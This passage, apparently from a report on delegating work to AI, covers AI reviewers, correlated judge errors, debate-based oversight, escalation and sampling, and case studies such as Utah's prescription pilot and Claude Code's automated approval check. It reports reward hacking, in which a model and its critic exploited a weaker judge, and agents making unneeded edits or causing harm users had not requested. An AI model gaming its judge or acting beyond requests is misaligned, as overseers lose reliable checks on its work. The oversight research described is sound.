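The data so far show little sign that AI review tools ease the load on reviewers. In the survey by Newman and colleagues, 82% of developers had used AI for review, and those who had were slightly more likely than the rest to say they struggled with the volume of work to review. This is weak evidence against the tools, because people with too much to review have the most reason to try them. Most firms may also have only just begun using them. Pipeline Mag reports that nearly 80% of the firms Chen and Stratton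 studied had used AI review tools by March 2026, but the tools had commented on only 11% of pull requests.

Firms can also reorganise. Across the 655 firms, labour spent on coding fell by 23% as labour spent on review rose, so managers or engineers were already moving effort to the slower stage. The companies Anthropic interviewed said their most valuable uses of AI often involved changing people's roles to fit the technology. He and colleagues compare this with the computers firms bought between the 1970s and the 1990s, which raised productivity only where firms also changed how people worked.

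However, firms can only move people into reviewing so quickly. In Chen and Stratton's data, people who already knew the code did 83% of the reviews. A firm that moves ten programmers from writing to reviewing doesn't get ten full reviewers at once, because they first have to learn the parts of the system they will be checking.

Review may not be the main obstacle. O'Reilly's *coding was never a bottleneck* cites data from CircleCI, a company whose software automatically builds and tests other companies' code. Automated runs rose by 59%, but for the median team, runs on the main version of the program fell by 7%. Only about 71% of builds succeeded, the lowest share in five years. Much of the new code was therefore failing automatic checks, which faster human review would not have fixed.

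Other limits arise before anyone writes code or after it is approved. The newsletter AI as Normal Technology calls much knowledge work a "decide-execute-deliver sandwich", in which AI speeds up the middle layer. Someone still has to decide what to build and get it to customers. In the app marketplaces that Demirer and colleagues studied, the number of apps rose but use did not, which suggests that some of the new software met no unfilled need and would not have been more useful if released faster.

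A firm with a long review queue therefore has to ask how much of the queued work is worth finishing. Woodruff recommends that programmers generate half as much code, limit the size of each change and review it themselves before passing it on. In the example at the start, a team that receives 12 drafts a day and can review only 10 falls further behind every week. If the authors dropped the four least useful drafts each day, the other eight would take half a day each.

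## Can AI do the checking?

A team with more drafts than it can review could have AI review some of them. The reviewer is usually a second model, or a fresh copy of the model that did the work. It may run tests, score the output against a rubric (a list of what good work should contain) or write a critique for a person to read.

*How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (Shen, Zhang and Wang, 2026) used a typical AI code reviewer. The reviewer received a description of a problem in Django, a framework for building websites, along with an AI agent's proposed fix. It could read the program's files, run commands and write its own tests. It then had to pass or fail the fix and list its findings.

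Many companies have AI review its own work. *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code* (Kerner, 2026) describes a November 2026 survey of 377 engineers and engineering leaders, run by the publisher LeadDev and sponsored by CodeRabbit, which sells AI code review. In the survey, 47% said their organisations rely on AI coding agents to review the code those agents wrote. But 82% said developers still manually review most or all AI-generated code, and 74% said a person always or usually verifies what an AI review tool flags.

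### How accurate are AI reviewers?

In 2025, GDPval's automated grader, which compares an AI's work with a professional's, agreed with human experts 66% of the time, nearly as often as two experts agreed with each other (71%). Patwardhan and colleagues found that the grader, which ran on GPT-5, agreed less with experts about work by capable OpenAI models, and they point to evidence that models often favour their own answers. But experts also agreed less with one another about the better models' work, so favouritism may not explain the whole difference.

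Newer models are more accurate on some tasks. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) had GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 pick the better of two answers. The models averaged 92% accuracy on 400 pairs from RewardBench, a benchmark for AI judges, but 71% on 300 pairs from a dataset about safety.

Shen and colleagues tested three Claude models on 90 Django fixes, of which 55 were wrong and 35 correct. Each model reviewed every fix at several effort settings, which control how much work it does before answering.

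| Reviewer and effort setting | Wrong fixes accepted | Correct fixes rejected | Cost per review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5.5, low | 67% | 6% | $0.04 |
| Opus 5.5, high | 45% | 6% | $0.12 |
| Sonnet 5.5, high | 49% | 9% | $0.05 |
| Haiku 5.5, high | 51% | 11% | $0.01 |

The best reviewer therefore had a detection rate, q, of 55%, which is in the range researchers have measured for people. A review cost 12 cents. If one in six fixes is wrong before review, about one in eleven of the fixes that Opus accepts at high effort is still wrong.

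These errors were harder to find than most, because nearly all the wrong fixes had passed the project's ordinary tests and failed only stricter ones. For 32 of the 55 wrong fixes, the stricter tests may have checked for something that wasn't in the problem description, so some of the "misses" may have been reasonable approvals. Two of the three researchers work for Trust My Bot, whose software has AI review every change, so they had little reason to make AI review look bad.

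AI reviewers have done better in science. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (Kim, Yoon and colleagues, 2026), 45 scientists spent 469 hours rating 2,960 criticisms of 82 papers from *Nature* and its sister journals. They judged whether each criticism was correct, important and well supported. GPT-5.2's criticisms met all three standards 60.0% of the time, compared with 48.2% for the best-rated human reviewer of each paper.

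That score measures the quality of a reviewer's criticisms, not the share of a paper's faults that the reviewer finds. The AI reviewers could make at most five criticisms per paper, while human reviewers averaged almost nine, which may have increased the AI's score. Overlap between reviewers is a better guide to detection. One AI reviewer raised 27% of the points a given human reviewer had raised, and a second human raised 26%. By this measure, adding an AI reviewer is about as useful as adding another person.

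### Do AI critiques help people review?

A critique can save a person time by pointing to the part of the work that needs attention. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) cites studies from 2022 and 2024 in which AI critiques helped people find flaws in summaries and code. The AI critics also reported problems that didn't exist.

The AI conference AAAI tried AI checking on a large scale by adding AI reviews to its 2026 submissions. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (2026) reports that 46.6% of the people running the review process agreed that the AI had found concerns a human reviewer would have struggled to catch, while 49.4% agreed that it had missed points a human would probably have caught. This suggests that AI and human reviewers are more useful together than either alone.

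Developers ignore most of what AI reviewers suggest. In *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (2026), Zhong, Noei and colleagues studied 278,790 review conversations from 300 open-source projects, with data through November 2025. Developers adopted 16.6% of suggestions from AI agents and 56.5% of those from people. The AI's suggestions may have been worse, but a program is also easier to ignore than a colleague.

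AI agents may be too willing to follow an AI reviewer's suggestions. In *Fixed or Deleted?* (2026), GitHub's Copilot reviewed five pull requests that had no defects, and coding agents then responded to its comments. The agents made unnecessary edits in 12 of 15 runs. Unless a person takes the time to check for false alarms, agents may act on them and add new faults.

AI help can also give reviewers more to review. *AI-Assisted Fixes to Code Review Comments at Scale* (2025) describes a randomised trial at Meta in which AI wrote patches in response to reviewers' comments. Reviews took longer when reviewers could see the patches, because they felt responsible for checking the patches too. The slowdown disappeared when Meta showed the patches to the code's authors and collapsed them for reviewers.

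### When checkers miss the same errors

If one checker misses 10% of errors, adding another with the same miss rate seems to leave only 1%. That is true only if the checkers' misses are independent. If each misses a share m and their misses have a correlation of ρ, the share that both miss is:

m² + ρ × m(1 − m)

If m is 10% and ρ is 0.5, this is 0.01 + 0.5 × 0.09, or 5.5%. The second checker catches 90% of all errors but only 45% of those the first missed. If ρ is 1, it catches none of the errors the first missed.

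Two 2025 studies, by Kim et al. and Goel et al., found that models from different companies tend to make errors on the same questions, according to *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026). Hossain and colleagues add that Goel et al. found models' errors became more alike as models became more capable.

Hossain and colleagues found the same pattern in newer models. On RewardBench, the errors of GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 had an average correlation of 0.56, and the models were wrong together 7.7 times as often as they would be if their errors were independent. At that rate, two judges that are each wrong 8% of the time would both be wrong in about 5% of cases instead of 0.6%.

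The researchers also estimate how many independent judges a panel of n judges is worth:

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Three judges whose errors have a correlation of 0.56 provide as much information as 1.4 independent judges. Ten judgements from older, weaker models, whose errors had a correlation of 0.21, provided as much as 3.5 independent ones. These figures don't measure how accurate a panel's majority vote is. The three newer models' majority vote was right 93.3% of the time, barely better than their individual average of 92%.

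Part of the 0.56 correlation may come from mistakes in the answer key, because accurate judges will all be marked wrong when the key is wrong. If 3% of the key were wrong and judges otherwise made independent errors in 5% of cases, the measured correlation would be 0.33. Hossain and colleagues found that adding wrong labels hardly changed the result for the older models, but those models made so many errors that a few wrong labels would matter less.

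Other studies also found that panels add little. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) tested nine judges from seven model families and found them worth about two independent votes. In *SLMJury* (2026), the best three-judge panel beat the best single judge by 0.06 percentage points. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4%. Weak models probably explain part of the majority's lower score. But models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average, which would not happen if weak models were guessing at random.

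Asking the same model again helps even less. Shen and colleagues repeated 20 of Opus's reviews, and every verdict stayed the same. They also had all three Claude models review three extra fixes at three effort settings. Two of the three fixes were wrong, and all nine reviews of each wrong fix accepted it.

Adding a weaker model as a checker can make errors more independent, but this helps only if that model is also good at finding errors. In the study by Hossain and colleagues, pairs of one newer and one older model had an error correlation of only 0.07. But a panel of six newer and five older models was right 91.5% of the time, less often than the three best models alone.

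### How can a weak judge supervise a stronger model?

A reviewer may also miss errors because the AI that did the work knows more than the reviewer does. *Scalable oversight* is research on how people or weaker AI systems can supervise more capable ones. In 2018, Irving and colleagues proposed one method, *debate*, in which AI systems argue in front of a judge. The hope is that a weak judge can recognise a flaw when another capable system points it out, even if the judge could not have found it alone.

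Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, used debate to train a Google model on competition-style mathematics:

1. The model writes a solution to a problem.
2. A copy of the model, acting as a critic, reads the solution and writes a short critique.
3. A weaker model reads the problem, the solution and the critique, then votes eight times on whether the final answer is right.
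4. The solver's score is the share of votes in its favour, and the critic's score is the rest. Reinforcement learning then trains the model in both roles.

The researchers knew the right answers but used them only to measure the results. When they trained the model without a critic, the judge approved more and more of its solutions while fewer were correct. This is *reward hacking*, in which the model learns to exploit the judge's mistakes instead of doing the task better. With a critic, the judge stayed accurate for much longer.

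Adding a critic raised the solver's best accuracy from 72.6% to 74.7%. Training on the right answers gave 77.3%, so debate closed 45% of the gap. The gain is only about two percentage points, but accuracy with the critic also lasted through further training, which matters because a developer without an answer key would not know when to stop training.

The main failure was that the critic learned to exploit the judge too. When critiques had no word limit, they grew much longer and the critic won on almost every problem, because the judge favoured long arguments. Kenton and colleagues solved this with limits of up to 150 words, but a critic may need more space than that to explain a subtle error.

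Debate has also helped human judges. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) ran experiments with 507 people on unfamiliar scientific and technological topics. Each person chose between two statements before and after reading two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argue about them. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%, which is still not much better than the 50% expected from guessing. It did not improve when a single AI argued for one side. Results for AI judges varied. In one set-up, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, though that fall could be due to chance.

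Work by Elasky and colleagues may help explain why the results vary. They tested debate on code and logic puzzles with five pairs of stronger and weaker models. Debate helped in three pairs. In those pairs, the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's claims for itself. In one of the two pairs where debate didn't help, the judge did its own checking in at least 67% of its correct verdicts when it had no critic, but in at most 31% when it had one. Five pairs are too few to establish a rule. One critique produced almost all of the benefit, so a company can skip the rest of the debate.

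### Does AI review remove the bottleneck?

Catalini and colleagues warn that using AI to check AI creates false confidence. If both miss the same errors, a company will record more work as verified while the number of hidden errors grows. Their argument is theoretical and presents no data, but the evidence on correlated errors supports its main assumption. The opposing view is that AI review makes R so small that even a mediocre checker is worth using.

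We can compare these views using the earlier example, in which AI makes a severe error in 1% of tasks and a human review costs $86 and catches 80% of those errors. Suppose instead that an AI reviewer reads every output and a person checks only the ones it flags. Based on Opus's results at high effort, the AI reviewer would flag about 6% of outputs, nearly all of them false alarms. Review would cost about $5.45 per output, 98% of it for the person's time. In the table, we assume the person judges every flag correctly.

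| Loss from a severe error | No review | AI reviews, person checks flags | Person reviews everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $10 | $10 | $88 |
| $10,000 | $100 | $51 | $106 |
| $50,000 | $500 | $233 | $186 |

AI review is the cheapest of these options when a severe error costs between about $1,000 and $32,000. Below $10,750, human review costs more than it saves, so without AI review the work would go unchecked. If the AI reviewer shares the writer's blind spots and catches only 10% of severe errors, the range shrinks to between about $5,000 and $11,600. A company that still believed the reviewer caught 55% would then use AI review for some work where human review would be cheaper.

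An AI reviewer is most likely to catch what the writer missed if it uses a different method from the writer's. For example, a reviewer that recalculates a market report's totals from the original data can find a wrong figure that looks plausible. Switching to another company's model, or even another type of model, may not be enough. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* compared language models with a different kind of AI judge and found that the language models also made nearly all of the errors that the other judge made confidently.

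Access to independent evidence helps for a similar reason. The results of a proof checker or a good test suite don't depend on a language model's opinions, so an AI reviewer that can run one doesn't have to rely only on its own judgement. Without the patient's blood tests, a second AI reviewing a prescription can only guess, as the first one did.

AI review also works better when a company knows which errors to look for. Adams and colleagues report that an automated system at Meta had reviewed more than 535,000 code changes and released more than 331,000. Its AI reviewer approves a change only if it is highly confident and recognises every part as a safe kind of edit, such as removing unused code. Each change must also pass a separate risk score and automatic checks. Developers later reversed these changes a third as often as others, and these changes caused incidents at one-fiftieth of the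 rate. But Meta chose them because they were low-risk, so they would probably have caused few problems even without review. A fairer test would randomly assign similar changes to AI or human reviewers.

AI could check each figure in the market report against its source, which is most of the tedious work. It would be less reliable at noticing that the report had overlooked a competitor, because the AI writer and the AI reviewer may have learned about the market from the same texts. In the LeadDev survey, Kerner reports, 38% of respondents said code review cycles had become slower since they adopted AI, and 25% said they had become faster. But AI also writes much of the code that needs review, so the delays might have been worse without AI reviewers.

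A company can test whether its checkers miss the same errors by giving them all the same 100 tasks, each with a planted error, and recording which errors each checker misses. If two checkers each miss ten errors and share one of those misses, their misses are close to independent. If they share five or six, the correlation is about 0.5, and the company should look for a different kind of second check.

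## How do organisations delegate without checking every output?

Even with AI reviewers, a company has to decide which outputs a person should still check. Checking everything may cost more than the AI saves, but without any checks the company can't tell how well the AI is working. The four main approaches between these extremes are to check a sample, send risky cases to a person, limit the damage an error can do, and reduce review as the AI builds a track record.

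### Sampling

Suppose an AI system produces 100,000 outputs a year and one in 10,000 is a severe failure, or ten a year. If a person checks 1,000 outputs at random, each failure has a 1% chance of being checked, and there is a 90% chance that the person finds none of the ten. The other 99,000 outputs take effect unchecked.

The same sample works well for common errors. If 5% of outputs contain a mistake, 1,000 checks will find about 50, which puts the true rate between roughly 3.6% and 6.4%. If an update to the AI doubles the rate, the next sample will show it. This assumes reviewers notice every mistake. If they notice half, they will report a rate of 2.5%, which the company has to correct for.

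Sampling can also stop a mistake that keeps recurring. For example, an update might leave the AI with a wrong rule for one kind of refund. If the company samples 1% of refunds, the AI will have issued 100 wrong ones, on average, by the time one turns up in the sample. At 10%, it will have issued ten. A company can therefore choose its sampling rate by asking how many copies of the same mistake it could correct afterwards.

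Checking risky outputs at a higher rate finds more failures for the same money. Suppose eight of the ten severe failures fall among 2,000 outputs that involve both a new customer and a large payment. If the reviewer checks 500 of those and 500 of the rest, they will find an average of two severe failures, 20 times as many as before. The 500 ordinary checks are still worth doing because only they can reveal a kind of failure that nobody expected. But the company can't simply average the results, because each ordinary check represents 196 outputs and each check on a risky output represents only four.

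### Escalation thresholds

If the AI system can estimate its own chance of error, the company can send a person only the cases above a set level of risk, the *escalation threshold*. In *On Optimum Recognition Error and Reject Tradeoff* (1970), C. K. Chow worked out where to set this threshold for pattern-recognition programs that can decline to answer. A program should decline when the expected loss from a wrong answer is greater than the loss from declining.

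If a review costs $20 and an error costs $5,000, a case is worth reviewing when its chance of error is above 20/5,000, or 0.4%. This applies the earlier rule for when to review to one case at a time. If the reviewer would catch only half of the errors, the threshold doubles to 0.8%.

With a threshold this low, most escalations will turn out to be unnecessary. Of 250 cases that each have a 0.4% risk, 249 are fine on average. A manager who raises the threshold because reviewers complain about false alarms may be making a serious mistake.

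The rule works only if the system's confidence separates cases with errors from those without. The table shows 10,000 cases, 100 of which contain an error. It is based on the assumption that reviewers catch every error in the cases they check.

| Policy | Cost of review | Errors that get through | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review nothing | $0 | 100 | $500,000 |
| Review everything | $200,000 | 0 | $200,000 |
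| Review the riskiest 10%, when they contain 90 of the errors | $20,000 | 10 | $70,000 |
| Review the "riskiest" 10%, when the confidence score is no better than chance | $20,000 | 90 | $470,000 |

Reviewing the riskiest tenth beats reviewing everything only if that tenth contains at least 65 of the 100 errors. A good score also helps reviewers catch a larger share of the errors they see, because people do this better when errors are more common. In the third row, 9% of the cases that reviewers see contain an error, instead of 1%.

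Escalation can't catch errors that the AI makes confidently. The AI's estimates of low risks are also hard to confirm, because 1,000 cases with a true risk of 0.4% contain only four errors on average. Companies therefore need to check a random sample of the cases that the AI did not escalate to find its confident errors.

### Limiting the loss

Sampling and escalation reduce losses only when a person finds the error. A company can instead reduce L, the loss when an error gets through. The database agent described earlier makes a ruinous plan perhaps once in 10,000 nights, which at $1 million per failure costs $100 a night on average. If a backup cuts the loss to $5,000 of staff time, the average falls to 50 cents. Even if the agent fails ten times as often as the company thinks, the average is only $5 a night. The failure rate is the hardest figure for the company to get, and with the backup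 it no longer needs a precise one.

A spending cap has a similar effect, but an agent limited to $200 per purchase can still lose $100,000 in 500 purchases, so it also needs a daily limit. Restricted permissions prevent some losses altogether. Replit's agent, for example, couldn't have deleted a live database without permission to change it.

Gradual rollout limits how often the same mistake can happen. In the earlier example, 1,000 clinics used one AI system that might have learned a wrong rule for an unusual combination of medicines. If only 20 clinics use the system at first, the wrong rule affects about 20 patients instead of 1,000, as long as somebody notices the harm before the other clinics join. They might notice severe bleeding in time, but probably not slow kidney damage.

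Undoing an action also depends on noticing the error in time. A company that keeps backups for 30 days can't use them to restore a record that an agent corrupted two months ago. Some errors, such as leaking a confidential file, can't be undone even if the company notices them immediately.

Irreversible actions seem to be rare. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined nearly a million tool calls (single actions, such as running a command or sending a message) by its customers' agents. About 0.8% of the calls appeared to be irreversible, and 80% of all the calls came from agents with at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions or human approval. If people had to approve only the irreversible actions, they would see about eight requests per 1,000 actions and might read each one properly. However, Anthropic's model Claude classified the actions, often with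 little information about the customer's wider system, and some of the actions may have been simulations. Reversible actions can also do harm before anyone reverses them.

### Staged delegation

In staged delegation, people check everything at first and check less as the track record grows. Early reviews are the most valuable because they catch errors and show how common errors are.

If a review costs $20 and a failure costs $5,000, review stops being worthwhile once the failure rate is below 0.4%. By the rule of three, it takes about 750 reviewed cases without a failure to be reasonably sure the rate is that low, which means $15,000 of reviews. If a failure costs $500,000, it takes 75,000 such cases and $1.5 million. A company that delegates in stages can therefore justify ending review when losses are moderate. When they are severe, it will usually have to limit them or keep reviewing.

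The plan should state in advance which results allow the work to move to the next stage and which would send it back to full review. Otherwise, the company will be deciding whether to continue when it is already tired of paying for reviews. New versions of the AI and new kinds of cases also need a period of closer checking.

### Prescription renewals in Utah

Doctronic's prescription pilot combines all four methods. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) sets out three phases:

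1. For the first 250 patients, a physician reviews each renewal before it goes to the pharmacy.
2. For the next 1,000 patients, physicians review every renewal afterwards.
3. From then on, physicians review 5–10% of renewals each month.

The AI must pass a case to a physician if, for example, the pharmacy database shows a newer prescription with a different dose. Patients and pharmacists can also ask for a physician. To limit the harm from mistakes, the agreement excludes controlled substances, new prescriptions and changes to treatment. Each renewal covers at most 90 days, and patients can get only a limited number before they must see a clinician.

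Other accounts describe the phases differently. Medical Economics reports that physicians review the first 250 renewals in each class of drug, and Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* says that the second phase checks only 10% of cases. The first difference matters because the agreement lists 192 medicines, so 250 patients in total would provide little more than one test of each on average. If physicians reviewed 250 renewals in each of the agreement's nine classes, they would review 2,250.

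The pilot did begin with physicians reviewing every renewal, and after seven months it was still in that phase, according to Fierce Healthcare.

In the first five months, the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases and passed the other 28% to a physician. The reviewing physicians agreed with 91% of the recommended renewals. They wanted more information, such as laboratory results, for the other 9%, according to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*. A second physician then reviewed those cases. For 97% of the recommended renewals, at least one physician thought the renewal was appropriate.

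Doctronic has publicly cited 97% agreement with doctors, but 91%, the rate of agreement with the first physician, is the fairer figure. A second physician reviewed only the renewals that the first had questioned, so the second review could raise the agreement rate but never lower it. Still, the second physician agreed with the AI in about two-thirds of the disputed cases, which suggests that much of the remaining 9% was ordinary disagreement between doctors.

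Nonalgorithmic summarises more recent, less favourable data that journalists obtained from the state. Of 2,317 requests from January through September, the AI completed fewer than 600. In 13 of the renewals that physicians reviewed (around 2%, if they reviewed about 600), both reviewers disagreed with the AI and raised a safety concern. The company reports no adverse events, but physicians were there to stop bad renewals. In the third phase, physicians would review a random 5–10% of renewals, so at least nine in ten cases like these 13 would go unreviewed.

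Physicians also judged 31% of the AI's escalations to be overly cautious. Adam Oskowitz, one of Doctronic's founders, told Fierce Healthcare that the company can "tune the system" to approve more. But according to TechTarget, the state's data sheet described overcaution as "appropriate and welcome" in a new system. Chow's rule supports the state's view, since a good threshold produces many unnecessary escalations when errors are serious.

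A more serious weakness is that the plan's testing protocol lists rates to measure, such as how often physicians agree with the AI, but sets no level the AI has to reach before the next phase. Doctronic's own physicians also did the reviewing. The health policy scholar Michelle Mello criticised the lack of any plan for independent evaluation, as Stanford FSI's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program* reports. The state has since begun its own review, with ten volunteer clinicians.

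Nobody yet knows whether the pilot saves physicians time, and it can hardly save much while they approve every renewal. Utah nonetheless went beyond renewals in October, when it authorised Nolla Health to have AI issue first-time prescriptions for conditions such as acne, also in three stages (Lund, 2026, *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'*).

### Breast screening in Sweden

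The MASAI trial provides much stronger evidence because it was randomised. It assigned about 106,000 women either to standard Swedish screening, in which two radiologists read every mammogram, or to a system in which AI gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* explains that one radiologist read mammograms with scores of 1 to 9, and two read those with a score of 10. *Augmentation or erosion?* brings together the results of the trial's three analyses.

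| Result | With AI | Double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of cancers that screening found | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of women without cancer whom screening cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Radiologists had to do 44% fewer readings. If double reading means exactly two readings per woman, the AI arrangement needed about 1.1 readings per woman.

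Interval cancers are cancers diagnosed after a clear screening and before the next one. They matter most for delegation because they include the cancers that screening missed. The AI group had 12% fewer than the comparison group, with a 95% confidence interval from 35% fewer to 18% more. Even in a trial this large, there were only about 82 interval cancers in the AI group and 93 in the comparison group, so the results can rule out a large increase but not a small one. Gommers and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, concluded that health services could consider adopting the system. Swedish charities and public bodies funded the research.

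It is less clear whether finding more cancers at screening helped patients. Screening with AI found 1.4 more per 1,000 women, but interval cancers, which are diagnosed between screenings, fell by only 0.2 per 1,000. Most of the extra cancers were therefore ones that a later screening might have found, or that would never have caused harm. Finding cancer earlier can save lives, but finding harmless cancer leads to needless treatment. The trial did not measure deaths or overdiagnosis.

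MASAI also doesn't show that AI can clear mammograms alone. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* used past screenings and found that the version in the trial gave its top score to 87.1% of the cancers that screening had found. If nobody had read the mammograms with lower scores, about one in eight of those cancers would have been missed. A newer version gave the top score to 93.5% of them. But both versions gave it to only about 45% of interval cancers, which radiologists had also missed, though some of those may not have been visible yet.

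### Approving what coding agents do

Programmers who use Anthropic's Claude Code can approve each of the agent's actions or let it approve them all automatically. In Anthropic's data from late 2025 and early 2026, more experienced users chose full automatic approval more often. People with fewer than 50 sessions used it in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% for people with about 750 sessions.

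Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with about 5% for new users. A turn is the agent's work between two user messages. Anthropic interprets the difference as a shift from approving every step to watching and stepping in when something goes wrong.

That is plausible, but interruptions are a poor measure of how many errors people catch. The user was supplying missing context or a correction in only 32% of them, and in 17% the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. People with 750 sessions are also those who kept using the product, so part of the rise in automatic approval may come from sceptics leaving.

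People seem to supervise complex work less closely than simple work. Among Anthropic's other customers, 87% of tool calls on the simplest tasks showed some human involvement, compared with 67% on complex ones. Approving every step becomes impractical when a task has hundreds of steps.

In August 2026, Anthropic stopped asking most individual and small-team users of Claude Code to approve each action. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) explains that an automated check lets safe actions through and blocks those that look destructive, irreversible or aimed at outside systems. If the check blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in a session, the user has to approve actions by hand again.

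The company had found that users approved 97% of permission requests. Most of those requests were probably harmless, so it ran an experiment to see whether people would notice a dangerous one. It paid 1,053 testers to do coding work and, partway through, replaced one request with a clearly dangerous command. The testers rejected 13.6% of these commands, while the automated check blocked 89%. The testers' rejection rate fell from about 17% early in the session to about 5% after 50 or more requests.

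Adding human approval to the check would have helped very little. Testers rejected only six of the 116 dangerous commands that the check allowed.

Anthropic has an interest in these results because it sells the agent, and people use the agent for longer jobs when it doesn't stop to ask. The testers worked in a test environment and had no data of their own to lose, so programmers at work may be more careful. Among real sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user had not asked for, compared with 2.4% of those with the automated check. But users chose their own settings, so the two groups may have been doing different work.

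People pay much more attention when they have a real decision to make. Claude Code users rejected 39% of the agent's plans but only 3% of its permission requests. In a separate analysis of about 400,000 sessions, Anthropic found that people made about 70% of the planning decisions and 20% of the decisions about how to carry out the plan. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems.

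### A customer service reversal

Klarna, a Swedish payments company, announced in February 2024 that an AI assistant was handling two-thirds of its customer service chats and doing the work of 700 full-time agents. It also reported that customers were as satisfied with the assistant as with people. In May 2025 its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, told Bloomberg that Klarna was recruiting people again so that customers could always speak to a person. He explained that the company had focused too much on cost, and quality had suffered.

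Klarna kept the assistant, so it reversed only part of the change. An average satisfaction score can look fine when most questions are easy and a minority of customers with difficult problems get poor help. Klarna has not published the data that would show whether this happened. An escalation threshold should send customers with unusual problems to a person. Letting them ask for a person is a simple safeguard when the AI can't detect its own failures. The Utah agreement gives patients the same right.

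### What the successful cases have in common

| Case | How it reduces checking | Main result | What people still do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utah renewals | Full review first, then a sample | First reviewer agreed with 91% of recommended renewals | Approved every renewal in the first phase; handle escalated cases |
| MASAI | Second reader only for the highest risk score | 44% less reading, more cancers found | One radiologist reads every mammogram |
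| Claude Code | Automated check blocks risky actions | Blocked 89% of dangerous commands; testers rejected 13.6% | Approve plans, interrupt, review high-stakes changes |
| Klarna | AI answers most chats | Lower quality, according to its chief executive | Talk to customers who want a person |

MASAI is the clearest success, and Anthropic's automated check is probably one too, though the evidence comes from the company that sells it. In both cases, somebody measured how well people did the same job. Without that comparison, Anthropic might have kept human approval that caught very little, and Swedish doctors could not have known that one reader with AI found more cancers than two without it. Utah has no such comparison, so it is unclear whether a 9% rate of disagreement is better or worse than the rate for renewals that doctors issue themselves.

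Both arrangements also use people where they add something, rather than simply spreading the same attention more thinly over more work. In the trial, a radiologist still read every mammogram, and the AI decided only whether a second radiologist should read it too. Programmers stopped approving individual commands but continued to judge plans.

In both cases, the task was narrow enough that designers could define a bad outcome beforehand (a missed cancer or a destructive command) and count how often it happened. Klarna's assistant had to handle whatever customers asked, and "lower quality" is much harder to count. This may explain the different results better than differences in the AI do, but four cases are too few to be sure.

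Published cases, like incident reports, are a selected sample. Researchers run large trials of systems they already expect to work, companies publish data about products they sell, and few firms announce that they have dropped an AI system. Nobody can work out from such reports how often delegation succeeds.

The Utah pilot should be an exception, because the agreement requires Doctronic to give the state a written report within 30 days of the end date, whether or not the pilot has gone well. The report must include any harm to patients, complaints and lawsuits.

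## Who pays for a rare failure, and how does that change what is delegated?

Firms may leave AI work unchecked when others bear much of the loss, L, as Catalini and colleagues warn. A firm's share of L depends on the law, its assets and its insurance.

### When a firm bears only part of the loss

In the running example, AI makes a severe error in 1% of its outputs, and a review costs $86 and catches 80% of these errors. If a severe error costs customers $50,000, review lowers the expected total cost from $500 per output to $186. But suppose the firm compensates customers for only one severe error in five, because most customers never find out what went wrong. The firm then pays an average of $10,000 per error. Its own expected cost is $100 per output without review and $106 with it, so it skips the review.

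One correction is to raise the damages for customers who win. *Liability for Accidents* (Shavell, 2008) shows that if an injurer pays in only one in five cases, damages should be five times the harm. Here that would be $250,000 per successful claim.

This doesn't work if the firm has less than $250,000. Shavell (1986) points out in *The Judgment Proof Problem* that someone with assets of $30,000 will treat a liability of $100,000 exactly like one of $30,000. The table applies this to three firms, each legally liable for a $1 million loss. As before, a person working alone costs $361 and makes a severe error 0.1% of the time.

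| Firm's assets | Unchecked AI | AI with review | Person alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 million or more | $10,000 | $2,086 | $1,361 |
| $100,000 | $1,000 | $286 | $461 |
| $10,000 | $100 | $106 | $371 |

The richest firm has a person do the work, the middle one has a person review the AI's work, and the poorest uses AI unchecked. The poorest firm's choice really costs $10,000 per output, but the firm expects to pay only $100 of that. (Real firms also care about their reputation, and their owners may not want to go bankrupt, so they may check more than this.)

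A small company can now use AI to do work that once required a large staff, so more of the firms that do risky work may have few assets. Some legal proposals would limit owners' liability further. *How to Count AIs* (2026) suggests a new kind of company, the A-corp, through which people would deploy AI agents while risking only their stake in it, though it says experience may show that owners should pay more. Shavell's remedies for firms that can't pay include minimum asset requirements, safety regulation and extending liability to a party with some control over the firm.

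### Negligence or strict liability?

Under *strict liability*, a firm pays for any harm it causes, however careful it was, while under *negligence* it pays only if it took less care than the court requires. A court applying strict liability needs to observe only the harm, but for negligence it must also determine how much care the firm should have taken and how much it took.

That is difficult when taking care means reading. Suppose a severe error costs $50,000. The reviewer can either do the usual review, which costs $86, or skim the output, which costs $5 and catches 10% of severe errors. The table shows the firm's expected cost per output.

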